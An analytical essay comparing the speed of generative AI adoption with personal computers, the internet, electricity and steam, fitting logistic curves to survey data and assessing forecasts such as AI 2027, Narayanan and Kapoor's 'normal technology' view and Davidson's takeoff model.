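*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory et al., 2025), written for the AI company Anthropic, calls AI's adoption speed "unprecedented". Within three years of ChatGPT's launch, 40% of American employees used AI at work. Electricity took more than 30 years to reach farms after it reached cities, and personal computers took 20 years to reach most homes. These are different kinds of adoption, because a power company had to run a line to each farm, while an employee could count as an AI user after opening a website a few times in a year.

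Bick and colleagues make a fairer comparison. They copied the wording of questions about computers that the US government had asked since 1984, and counted the years from each technology's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the internet's opening to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. Computers reached 20% of adults after three years. The internet reached 20% after two years and 60% after seven. Generative AI reached 45% in less than two years and 60% in about three and a half.

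AI's lead over computers is smaller at work, and it depends on revised figures for late 2024. Bick and colleagues originally found that 27% of workers used generative AI two years after ChatGPT, against 25% who used a computer three years after the IBM PC, and called the two about equally fast. Using the revised figures, they conclude that AI has spread faster at work too. According to their tracker, AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time computers took, although the share has since fallen to 40.5% in the latest reading.

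The comparison depends on the start date chosen for each technology, and Bick and colleagues chose theirs partly by asking ChatGPT. Popular home computers, including the Apple II, were already on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make computer adoption look even slower. But the 1984 question covered any computer, including terminals connected to the large machines that offices had used for years, so part of the 25% reflects use that began before the PC. AI's start date is also debatable. OpenAI began giving developers access to its GPT-3 model in 2020, and counting from then would shrink AI's lead over the internet considerably. For a fair comparison, the internet's count would then also have to include its years as a tool for specialists.

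**Price and equipment.** In 1981 the IBM PC started at $1,565, without a screen. Going online in 1995 usually took a computer, a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free, and by 2022 about 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access. These differences probably explain why AI's lead over the PC was greatest outside work, where 34% of adults used AI in late 2024, while only 5% had used a computer at home in 1984. AI spread quickly partly because it relied on computers and internet connections, which had taken longer to spread. 4G similarly built on existing networks. Other free online services, such as search engines and social networks, would be a better reference class than the PC for how many people try AI.

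A low price also makes each adoption weaker evidence of value. An employer who bought a PC for a clerk in 1984 presumably expected it to be worth a lot, while someone trying a free chatbot only has to expect it to be worth a few minutes of their time.

**Frequency.** Three years after launch, 40.7% of workers used generative AI, compared with 25% for computers. But only 12% used AI every day. The 1984 survey did not cover how often people used their computers, so we can't compare daily use. Computers may have been ahead on daily use if most of the workers who used them were clerks and secretaries who sat at a terminal all day.

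AI's growth since August 2024 has been less unusual than its start. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the rise from 44.6% to 60.8% of adults in two years implies a logistic growth rate r of 0.33 a year, compared with 0.36 for the internet's rise from 20% to 60% in five years. The evidence for record speed comes almost entirely from the first two years, when adoption depended mainly on whether people had heard of ChatGPT and wanted to try it.

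### A curve for American firms

The Census Bureau asked the same question from November 2025 until early October 2026. The first and last readings, 17.3% and 24.6%, are 322 days apart, or 0.88 years. If every firm will eventually use AI, a logistic curve through them works out as follows:

1. **Divide users by non-users.** The ratio was 17.3/82.7 = 0.209 at the start and 24.6/75.4 = 0.326 at the end.
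2. **Find the growth rate.** On a logistic curve, the natural logarithm of this ratio rises by r each year. It rose by ln(0.326/0.209) = 0.444 in 0.88 years, so r is about 0.50.
3. **Project forward.** Half of firms use AI when the ratio reaches 1. The logarithm has to rise by another ln(1/0.326) = 1.12, which takes 1.12/0.50 = 2.2 years and leads to the end of 2028.

Now suppose that only 60% of firms will ever find AI worth using. We then count only the non-users that will eventually adopt, which are 42.7% of all firms at the start and 35.4% at the end. The ratios become 0.405 and 0.695, and r rises to 0.61. But growth slows near the 60% ceiling, so reaching half of all firms takes 3.2 years.

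| Ceiling | r | October 2027 | October 2028 | October 2030 | Half of firms use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 35% | 47% | 71% | End of 2028 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 34% | 42% | 53% | End of 2029 |
| 40% | 0.84 | 31% | 36% | 39% | Never |

At a growth rate of 0.50, adoption takes about nine years to go from 10% to 90%. Hybrid maize took the same time in Georgia and half as long in Iowa. Electric power in American factories took about 33 years, and steam in Britain about 95. These two figures measure shares of horsepower, which rise only when a factory changes its machinery, whereas a firm counts as an AI user much sooner.

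Under the old question, adoption rose from 3.7% to about 10% in two years, which also gives an r of about 0.5 and so provides some independent support for the growth rate. Joining the two series would wrongly count the change in wording as growth and raise r to about 0.7.

None of the ceilings has similar support. As with the EU figures, two data points cannot determine the ceiling, because the logistic curve's growth rate and midpoint are also unknown.

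The readings between the two points do little to show which of the three curves in the table fits best. At the end of April 2026, halfway through the period, the curves are at 20.7%, 20.8% and 21.0%. The survey can move by more than that difference in two weeks, as it did when it fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between late January and early February. The readings around the end of April were just under 20%, below all three curves, because growth sped up afterwards. With a ceiling of 100%, r was about 0.35 in the first half of the period and 0.65 in the second. At the faster pace, half of firms would be using AI by the middle of 2028.

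Faster growth gives no sign of a nearby ceiling but doesn't rule one out, and curves fitted this early usually put the ceiling too low. Executives expect little more growth in the number of firms using AI. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 69% said their firms were using it, and 75% expected to be within three years. In a later round, in mid-2026, only a net 4% of firms expected to start. If the executives are right, adoption is nearly complete by the survey's broad measure, though the Census Bureau's measure is still at 25%.

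Firms' plans have lately been a good guide to their AI use over shorter periods. TechInformed describes a government study that compared how many firms expected to use AI with how many did six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use it, and about 21% did. In 2023, firms expected the share to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. Six months is too short to show where adoption will stop.

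With more data, a 40% ceiling should be easy to recognise by October 2027, when it implies that 31% of firms will be using AI, compared with 34 or 35% under the higher ceilings. Ceilings of 60% and 100% will take longer to tell apart, because their curves are only one percentage point apart in October 2027 and five points apart a year later.

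## Forecasts of AI adoption that rely on history

Two widely discussed AI forecasts appeared within two weeks of each other in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by a research group called the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which AI companies automate their own programming and then build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, during 2027. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet and forecasts that its largest economic and social effects will take decades.

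*AI 2027* takes the inside view, while Narayanan and Kapoor take the outside view. The two forecasts differ on both how capable AI will become and how fast people will adopt it. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other, so claims about adoption need to be scored separately from claims about capability.

### Decades, by comparison with electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary they reviewed in draft, lists these as inventing new methods, turning them into products, people and firms choosing to use the products, and changing organisations, laws and habits to suit.

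Different factors limit the speed of each stage. GPT-4 reportedly did very well on the bar exam, but a useful legal product takes much more work because lawyers' jobs don't consist of answering exam questions. Self-driving cars took over two decades because engineers had to keep testing them on real roads. In a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan compared the last stage to the electrification of factories.

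According to the first published estimate, which the essay cited, about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that, depending on the measure, AI might be spreading much more slowly than the PC had. A later version of that research, by Bick and colleagues, put the share of work hours at 1 to 5% for late 2024, and the share was 5.3% in August 2026. The comparison remains unsettled without data on how often people used early PCs.

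In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the world in 2027 would look pretty much like it did in 2025, their only dated forecast. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045 because they thought such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence.

They also wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, because they expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly. That is consistent, but it means only data on use and its effects can test the forecast, and they name no figure that would count against it. Their most concrete predictions are about capability instead. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

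The guide's evidence for slow adoption is mixed, because in one case a change to the product removed much of the delay. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. But Narayanan and Kapoor add that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began selecting the right model automatically.

They also point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months and then apparently took a year to reach 200 million, as if the curious early adopters had all signed up already. The slowdown did not last. According to *7. AI*, a set of notes for a finance course at New York University, 10% of the world's population was using ChatGPT by mid-2025, which would be about four times the 200 million.

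Jason Crawford had made a similar forecast for Roots of Progress (2024), using steam engines, electric motors and farming as the reference class. Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so Crawford guessed that the transition to AI would take decades. The trend towards faster transitions is based on only two earlier cases, and it could equally support a forecast of 15 years or 50.

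Crawford expected only modest economic gains in the next few years, which fits the small effects that firms report so far. But some of his reasons quickly became outdated. In October 2024 he wrote that developers were still adapting AI to use tools such as a web browser, and in July 2025 OpenAI released an agent that could use one. Steam spread slowly partly because it needed a century of engineering improvements, and AI may need much less time for comparable improvements.

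Past predictions of social change made directly from what a machine could do provide a better argument for caution. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that projections show radiology growing for decades. In 1973 the *New York Times* suggested that cash machines might replace three quarters of bank tellers, but teller numbers grew because cheaper branches let banks use tellers for more valuable services. People remember these examples because the predictions failed, so the examples can't show how often such predictions fail.

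### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

A forecast based on history also depends on what kind of invention AI resembles. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare it with three:

- **The light bulb** made work easier wherever people installed it. Productivity grew faster while light bulbs were spreading, then returned to its usual rate of growth at a permanently higher level.
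- **The dynamo** led to further inventions, such as new factory layouts, and kept improving. Each advance started another round of adoption, so the boost to growth lasted longer.
- **The microscope** made research itself more productive, which can raise growth for as long as researchers keep finding new uses for it.

"Generative AI at the Crossroads: Light Bulb, Dynamo, or Microscope?" concludes that generative AI has features of both the dynamo, a technology with uses across the economy, and the microscope, a tool that leads to further inventions. It warns that economies have taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies, but does not estimate how long AI will take.

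The list of general-purpose technologies, adapted from an earlier book, has only 16 entries, from the domestication of plants to the internet. Some, including the factory system and lean production, are ways of organising work.

The comparison with the microscope has held up well. AI now produces major mathematical results, including OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. These results are evidence about research and give little indication of how soon an insurance office will change how it handles claims.

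Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) forecasts a pattern similar to the light bulb's. AI's contribution to annual productivity growth would peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then fade as adoption levels off, leaving a lasting boost of 0.04 points. GDP would be 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 than without AI.

The forecast has AI's economic effect peaking at the level Crafts estimated for steam in Britain between 1830 and 1850. It puts that peak ten years after ChatGPT's release, whereas steam took more than a century after Newcomen's pump to reach its own. The modellers caution that they had little data on AI's early effects, and nobody can check the forecast peak until the 2030s.

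### Ordinary adoption and everyday life

Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, calls the pattern of generative AI adoption so far "totally normal, and boring even" in a November 2026 talk, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026). He compares it with decades of sociological research on how people take up new tools. Hype encourages people to experiment, early adopters show what is possible, and others follow slowly once they can see that the tool is useful. People stop using tools that do not help.

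Vinsel's description is plausible, but it would fit almost any adoption curve. If the fall in AI use at work in August 2026 continues, Vinsel could say that people tried AI and found it disappointing, and if use recovers, that they are learning to use it. Vinsel gives no number or date that would separate normal from abnormal adoption. The claim that most people do not rush to adopt new technologies also fits poorly with the 40% or more of American adults who used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, unless trying a free chatbot does not count as adoption.

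In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) describes the present as the first half decade of a 50-year process, but also allows that it could take a century. Lambert compares AI with the industrial revolutions, which gave ordinary people cheaper clothes, indoor plumbing, bicycles and better lighting. So far, AI has given most ordinary people better search and amusing pictures. During a few weeks off for a wedding, Lambert used AI only for search and creative work, such as a seating chart.

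The comparison is a little unfair because it sets AI's first four years against everything two industrial revolutions produced over many decades. Someone living in the first few years of factory spinning would not have noticed much change at home either.

Lambert expects office and professional work to change much sooner. He writes that AI is already as fundamental as electricity to this half of the American economy, or will be soon as agents improve over the next 18 months, so the forecast's deadline is roughly March 2028. One reasonable reading of "as fundamental as electricity" is that most office work must use AI. AI use is far below that level, at 5.3% of all work hours.

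### A curve and a cycle

Other researchers have tried to describe AI's spread mathematically. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, fitted the same curve to language models, mobile phones, personal computers, fixed broadband and electric vehicles. They used the Gompertz:

L(t) = A exp(−B exp(−Ct))

- **A** is the ceiling.
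- **B** shifts the curve earlier or later.
- **C** is the growth rate.

They found a B of 0.927 and a C of 1.31 for language models, and concluded that the models had skipped the slow start of a normal S-curve and gone straight into "hyper-growth".

The finding depends heavily on its measure of diffusion, which counts everyone who speaks a language for which at least one conversational model was openly available. The first model in a language therefore adds all of that language's speakers at once, even if none of them uses it. This is closer to measuring whether a technology is available than what share of people have adopted it, but the comparison is with technologies that people usually have to buy.

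The parameters also do not rule out a slow start. Before fitting, Occhini and colleagues rescaled time so that each technology's record had an average date of zero and the same spread, so B depends on which years the record covers. Growth is fastest at t = ln(B)/C, which for these values is −0.06, almost exactly the middle of the record. If the record has one figure a year from 2020 to 2024, the fitted curve begins below 1% of its ceiling and ends at about 85%, which looks like an ordinary S-curve compressed into a few years.

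They have stronger evidence that the gap between languages is growing. English has gained up to 50,000 new models in a year on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, while the least-served languages gain about four. They expect the gap to keep widening unless someone intervenes, but don't say by how much or by when.

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, ask whether AI could go through a boom and a bust. ("AI winter" is the usual name for a period when funding and interest collapse.) The core of their model follows the supply x, demand y and investment z for one technology. A dot means the rate of change:

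ẋ = bz − dx

ẏ = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

ż = αxy − cz

Investment creates supply at rate b, and supply wears out at rate d. Demand grows along a logistic curve towards a maximum, u, but falls as supply satisfies it. Sales, αxy, attract more investment, which fades at rate c. If investment raises supply strongly enough, supply overshoots demand, sales and then investment fall, and the cycle starts again. When Roman and Bertolotti link ten technologies so that growth in one expands the market for its neighbours, the cycles can become chaotic.

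Forecasting with the model requires a threshold, which can be derived for a single technology. Setting all three rates of change to zero gives a steady level of demand, y = cd/(αb). In the simplest case, where r, c and d all equal 1, that level is stable only if it is above about 19% of maximum demand. Below that, the market swings between boom and bust. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the model cannot be used to determine whether AI is above or below the threshold.

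Roman and Bertolotti's model can reproduce the boom and bust in non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital certificates that people traded heavily in 2021. But NFTs are a poor reference class for AI adoption because many buyers hoped only to resell them at a profit.

### A number for 2030

The most useful forecast of AI adoption so far comes from a panel of 339 experts in industry, academia and policy, organised by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports their median forecast that AI will assist 18% of American work hours in 2030. The experts could reason however they liked, so the forecast has no single reference class.

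*Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a play-money prediction market, gives medians of 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027. The market will resolve using a later round of the survey by Bick and colleagues, or a similar study that a panel of experts selects.

Steady growth from 4% to 8% would put the share at about 5.7% in 2026. The survey found 6.3% in May and 5.3% in August, so the panel's forecast is roughly on course. But extrapolating from the two readings gives very different forecasts for 2030. The share was about 4.1% in November 2024. It grew 33% a year from then until May 2026, and at that rate would reach about 20% in May 2030. Growth from November 2024 to August 2026 was 16% a year, which would bring the share to 9.5% in August 2030.

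Forecasters could have used history to make equally specific forecasts. The forecasts in the table start from 5.3% of work hours in August 2026, apply the logistic growth rates of earlier technologies, and assume a ceiling of 100%.

| Growth rate borrowed from | r per year | Work hours using AI in August 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Steam power in Britain | 0.05 | 6% |
| Electric power in US factories | 0.13 | 9% |
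| Internet use by US adults | 0.36 | 19% |
| Hybrid maize in Iowa | 1.02 | 77% |

The panel's 18% is close to the internet's rate. A forecast that AI will spread like electricity implies a rate nearer 9%. None of these rates is a perfect match, because the internet figure counts people, while the steam and electricity figures count horsepower. But stating a number would at least show which historical comparison a forecaster has in mind.

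Another historical pattern supports faster forecasts. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that the time successful technologies take to reach 70% of American households has fallen steadily since 1900, when the trend line was at about 40 years. As with adoption lags, the trend leaves out recent technologies that are spreading slowly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's separate 2026 study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and AI experts to suppose that AI capabilities improve rapidly. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, the median economist expects GDP to grow by only 3.3% a year by 2030 if AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, compared with official forecasts of around 2%. AI experts expect 3.7%. Both groups evidently think that firms would take years to make full use of such systems, or that other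 limits would hold back growth.

### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027* contains far more dated predictions than any of the historical forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The estimate is averaged by category so that predictions about computing power, which make up 7 of the 15 numerical predictions, do not dominate it. Most of the categories still concern capability or computing power, so the 65% figure does not measure the pace of adoption.

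The predictions most closely related to adoption were more accurate. The scenario predicted that the leading company would have $18 billion in annualised revenue by late 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It also correctly predicted that AI agents would struggle to gain wide use in mid-2025 while specialised coding agents began to change programming. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, about four months later than in the scenario.

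Some of the qualitative predictions were too easy to get right. The forecasters rated their prediction that many companies would find ways to fit AI agents into their work "broadly accurate", but it is hard to imagine what could have happened in 2025 to make them rate it wrong. Revenue is a fairer test, though it reflects spending by the heaviest users more than the number of people who use AI.

Other forecasters made larger mistakes about revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey designed partly to track how closely events followed a scenario like *AI 2027*. Respondents predicted about half the combined revenue that the leading AI companies earned. They were too optimistic about a test of programming ability, expecting a top score of 88% when the best model achieved 81%. Customers' spending on AI in 2025 therefore grew faster than respondents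 expected, while performance on this test improved more slowly. If capabilities advance quickly and adoption lags behind, one would expect the opposite pattern.

The next test of the scenario's revenue forecast is due this month. The scenario predicts that the leading company will reach $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026. Revenue would have to almost triple in a year, and one of the scenario's authors has said that actual revenue has risen further above the forecast since they graded it.

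The AI Futures Project's forecasts of AI capability have moved a lot, starting with a shift to later dates during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes, but added AI companies' revenue as a way to predict when programming would be fully automated.

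In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

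If METR is right, AI is accelerating its own development five months earlier than in the original scenario. But the November forecast is about what AI will be able to do, not how widely it will be used. In December 2027, AI could be able to do all of an accountant's work while most accountants still do it themselves.

Kokotajlo's own record is a good reason to separate forecasts of the technology from forecasts of its social effects. In 2021 he wrote an essay describing the world of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about social effects overall did not get even the direction right. Kokotajlo has conceded the second point.

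### Which forecasts could have been wrong

The table sets out what each forecast says about adoption or its effects.

| Forecast | Past cases used | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots of Progress | Steam, electric motors, farming | Transition takes decades | Too early to judge |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Electricity, the internet | Large effects take decades; 2027 much like 2025 | Fits the small effects so far; no threshold given |
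| Baily and colleagues | Light bulb, dynamo, microscope | Productivity rises after a slow start | No date or number |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Early evidence on AI itself | Productivity boost peaks at 0.2 points in 2032 | Testable in the 2030s |
| Murphy and colleagues | Left to each expert | 8% of US work hours in 2027, 18% in 2030 | Roughly on course, at 5.3% in August |
| How to Think About Technology | Sociology of adoption | Gradual spread through information and learning | No date or number |
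| Lambert | Industrial revolutions | 50 years to spread; basic to office work by about March 2028 | Open |
| Occhini and colleagues | Phones, PCs, broadband, electric vehicles | Gap between languages widens | No date or size |
| Roman and Bertolotti | Computing, NFTs | Bust if investment is too high | No date or measured threshold |
| AI Futures Project | None; a scenario | Leading company's revenue: $18 billion in late 2025, $55 billion in late 2026 | First slightly too low; second due this month |

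Forecasts built on history have not done better than the scenario on the few adoption claims that can be checked. Most have not been wrong either, but only because they predict nothing definite before the 2030s. The clearest failure was the European Commission's forecast of 17% for 2030, which extended AI's own short history. Firms passed that level five years early. That forecast and the revenue forecasts from the survey respondents and the scenario were all too low, so recent errors about adoption have mostly been underestimates.

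Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that revenue and adoption shares don't test their forecast, since they expect the delay to come when organisations change how they work. So far, few firms report any effect on employment or sales per employee, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But *AI 2027* also did not predict that AI would have transformed most workplaces by now. The two forecasts differ most about 2027 and after, so the evidence to date hardly favours one over the other.

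If Lifland and colleagues are right about capability, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument could be tested sooner than most people expected. Suppose that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their argument implies that its use would still grow gradually. If the share of work hours using AI rose from 5% to 30% within two years, matching the speed of hybrid maize in Iowa, the comparison with electricity would be hard to defend. If the share rose only to 8 or 9%, the result would support their argument.

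## Which features of the past carry over to AI

Electricity is a good guide to AI only if whatever slowed electricity also slows AI. The same goes for steam, printing and farming, which each spread slowly for different reasons. The table lists the main obstacles, with a judgment of how far each applies to a firm considering AI today.

| What slowed adoption | Earlier example | Does it slow AI in firms? |
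|---|---|---|
| Children had to grow up with the skill | Farming, literacy | Hardly |
| Few people could teach the craft | Copper, printing | A little |
| Someone had to build a network | Electric power | Little for chatbots, more for heavy use of agents |
| The machine was poor or expensive at first | Steam, tractors | Yes, but AI is improving much faster |
| Workplaces needed redesigning | Electric motors | Yes |
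| Qualified people had to check the results | Ottoman printing | Yes |

The obstacles that have mostly disappeared delayed first use of past technologies, while those that remain mainly delay heavy use. History is therefore weak evidence that the share of firms using AI will grow slowly, but better evidence that firms will be slow to change how they work.

### Three cases, or fewer

The claim that general-purpose technologies take decades to yield economic gains usually rests on steam, electricity and computing. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) uses all three as historical parallels and concludes that the full effects take time because the economy has to reorganise. Steam's gains came only after 1830, about 118 years after Newcomen's pump. The productivity surge from electric motors took about 40 years to reach American factories. Computers took about 24 years, from the microprocessor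 in 1971 to the productivity gains of the mid-1990s.

Three lags are too few to predict a fourth with any precision. If they are independent draws from a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the typical lag is 48 years, but the 90% range for AI's lag, counted from ChatGPT's release, runs from about 3 years to 750.

Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because the cases are not independent. Many early power stations ran on steam, computers run on electricity, and most of the evidence comes from Britain and the United States. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who pointed out in the 1880s that societies being compared might have copied customs from each other. The interpretation isn't independent either, since economists came to see the computer's slow start as part of a pattern partly because Paul David had compared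 it with the dynamo.

A longer list of cases would be of limited help. The encyclopedia article *General purpose technology* cites a count of 24 such technologies, but nobody has even rough adoption shares for the oldest ones. People also tend to recognise a general-purpose technology only after it has spread through the economy, so the list, like the large datasets, leaves out failures.

Firms don't necessarily adopt general purpose technologies for similar reasons. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb point out in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* that each one provides a distinct benefit. Steam was a new source of power, while the internet made communication easier.

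### Scale without speed

One response to the shortage of cases is to use older ones, but only for the questions they can answer. Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, argues that AI will end the keyboard's position as the default tool of office work. Hua sorts earlier changes in how people produced text by what they can predict:

- **Writing and printing** changed how societies stored and organised knowledge. Hua accepts them as evidence of how large AI's effects might be, but not of how fast they will come.
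- **Typewriters and computer keyboards** changed how offices worked. Hua accepts these as evidence of speed. About 25% of American workers used a computer keyboard in 1984, and roughly 50% did by 1993.
- **Touchscreens** show how fast people take up a new device. Smartphones reached 35% of American adults within four years of the iPhone's launch. But their owners went on typing, so touchscreens are no guide to how fast an old task disappears.

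Writing took millennia to spread because societies had to reorganise how they remembered and taught things. Printing needed presses, paper and a book trade. AI runs on devices and networks that people already have, so Hua sees no reason to expect it to take as long to spread.

Birth rates and family moves set the pace at which farming spread, and they have no bearing on a software subscription. That is a good reason to ignore the speed of older cases like farming. But the same test would exclude electricity, which needed power stations and wires, and perhaps the PC, which employers had to buy. Applying the test consistently would remove most of the slow precedents and leave the fast ones.

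The claim about scale deserves more doubt than Hua gives it. People study writing and printing because their effects were large, so these cases cannot show that the next information technology will have large effects. Even the size of printing's effect is uncertain, as Dittmar's wide range of estimates shows.

Hua forecasts that AI-assisted dictation will replace typing for some valuable tasks, such as clinical notes, within 3 to 7 years, but that heavily regulated sectors will take 15 to 30 years to reorganise around it. In the evidence Hua gives from hospitals, the delay was much shorter than 15 years. Individual doctors adopted AI note-takers within months, and hospitals took 18 to 24 months to restructure how they kept records.

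### When the technology helps to install itself

The strongest argument against using history is that AI could remove obstacles to its own adoption. No steam engine ever redesigned a mill.

Improvements in AI also reach users sooner. Steam engines took more than a century to become efficient, and a mill owner had to buy new equipment to benefit. When an AI company releases a better model, most customers can switch to it within days. Anthropic's Economic Index report suggests that rapid improvement reinforces fast adoption. It could also slow adoption at some firms, since a manager who expects a much better model next year has a reason to put off building an expensive system around the current one.

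The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, arguing that slow adoption mostly shows that current models lack abilities the jobs require. He reasons that a truly human-level AI would be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee, because it could read all the company's messages and documents in minutes. The firm could also copy a system that had already proved itself, whereas it can't be sure a new hire will do well. Companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties.

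If Patel is right, AI's measured growth rate is a poor guide to the future as well. It would reflect the limits of today's models, and use could jump when a model overcomes them. Forecasters could not predict that jump from the history of electricity or from a curve fitted to recent surveys.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that the delays are real even when the product works. He said start-ups adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many months before a large food company does. The large company has to get it through legal, security and compliance reviews, and then plan how to introduce it to thousands of developers. Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not "infinitely fast". Anthropic profits when customers expect rapid change, so his account of the delays is more convincing than his prediction about speed.

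One obstacle Amodei mentions is old software that a firm has to rewrite before an AI agent can work with it. AI has made this rewriting cheaper. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days. According to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

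These are good examples of AI reducing the cost of adoption, but they are favourable cases. Engineers rewriting a program know what it is supposed to do and can compare the new version with the old one. A firm reorganising its claims department has no working copy of the new department to test against.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, models how AI could speed up its own development. A simplified version has three steps:

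1. AI becomes able to do a share f of the tasks in AI research.
2. Researchers spend their time on the remaining tasks. If all tasks used to take equally long and AI's share now takes no time, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast.
3. Faster research produces AI that can do a larger share, and the cycle repeats.

Research goes 1.25 times as fast with f at 20%, and 1.67 times as fast with f at 40%. Davidson's estimates for those shares are slightly higher, at about 1.3 and 1.8. In his simulations, the loop shortens the time from AI that could readily do 20% of all cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them by a factor of about 2.5. His median estimate for that period was about three years.

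A RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, presents Davidson's model as a reason to expect faster adoption. Davidson was more cautious. He expected the actual use of AI to take about ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, assuming that developers can make the AI safe. His reasons included the usual delays, opposition from workers and organisations that AI would replace, and reluctance to let AI make important decisions.

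He also saw ways around those barriers. Very capable AI might persuade regulators to allow wider use. AI companies might keep their best models for research at first, then release them all at once when further research brought less benefit.

Going from 20% to 95% in ten years is slower than the three years for capability, but on a logistic curve it still requires a growth rate of about 0.43 a year, slightly faster than the spread of internet use among American adults. Someone who accepts Davidson's reasons for delay should still expect AI to take over tasks about three times as fast as electric motors took over factory power.

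Recent evidence suggests that the loop has begun. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 46% is not a suitable value for f in the formula, because it covers only tasks of one length that staff chose to hand over. Success also varied widely, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Even if AI did 90% of research tasks instantly, research would go only ten times as fast, because the remaining tasks would limit the overall speed.

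Narayanan argues that the loop depends on adoption because AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption will also slow its improvement. OpenAI's results count against this for software research, which an AI company can carry out and test on its own computers. The argument is more plausible for nursing or construction, where AI has to get the experience it needs in other people's workplaces.

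Hardware may also slow the feedback loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback through better software, better chip designs, and the production of more chips, each with longer delays than the last. Chip supply also affects adoption. An agent working all afternoon uses far more computing power than a chatbot answering a few questions, so heavy use of AI still depends on some construction.

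### Liability, regulation and physical work

Even with a capable model, people still have to decide who is liable for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns already strictly limit how fast AI is adopted for high-stakes decisions. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, including in criminal sentencing and insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a sepsis-detection tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

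AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that these examples show the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system.

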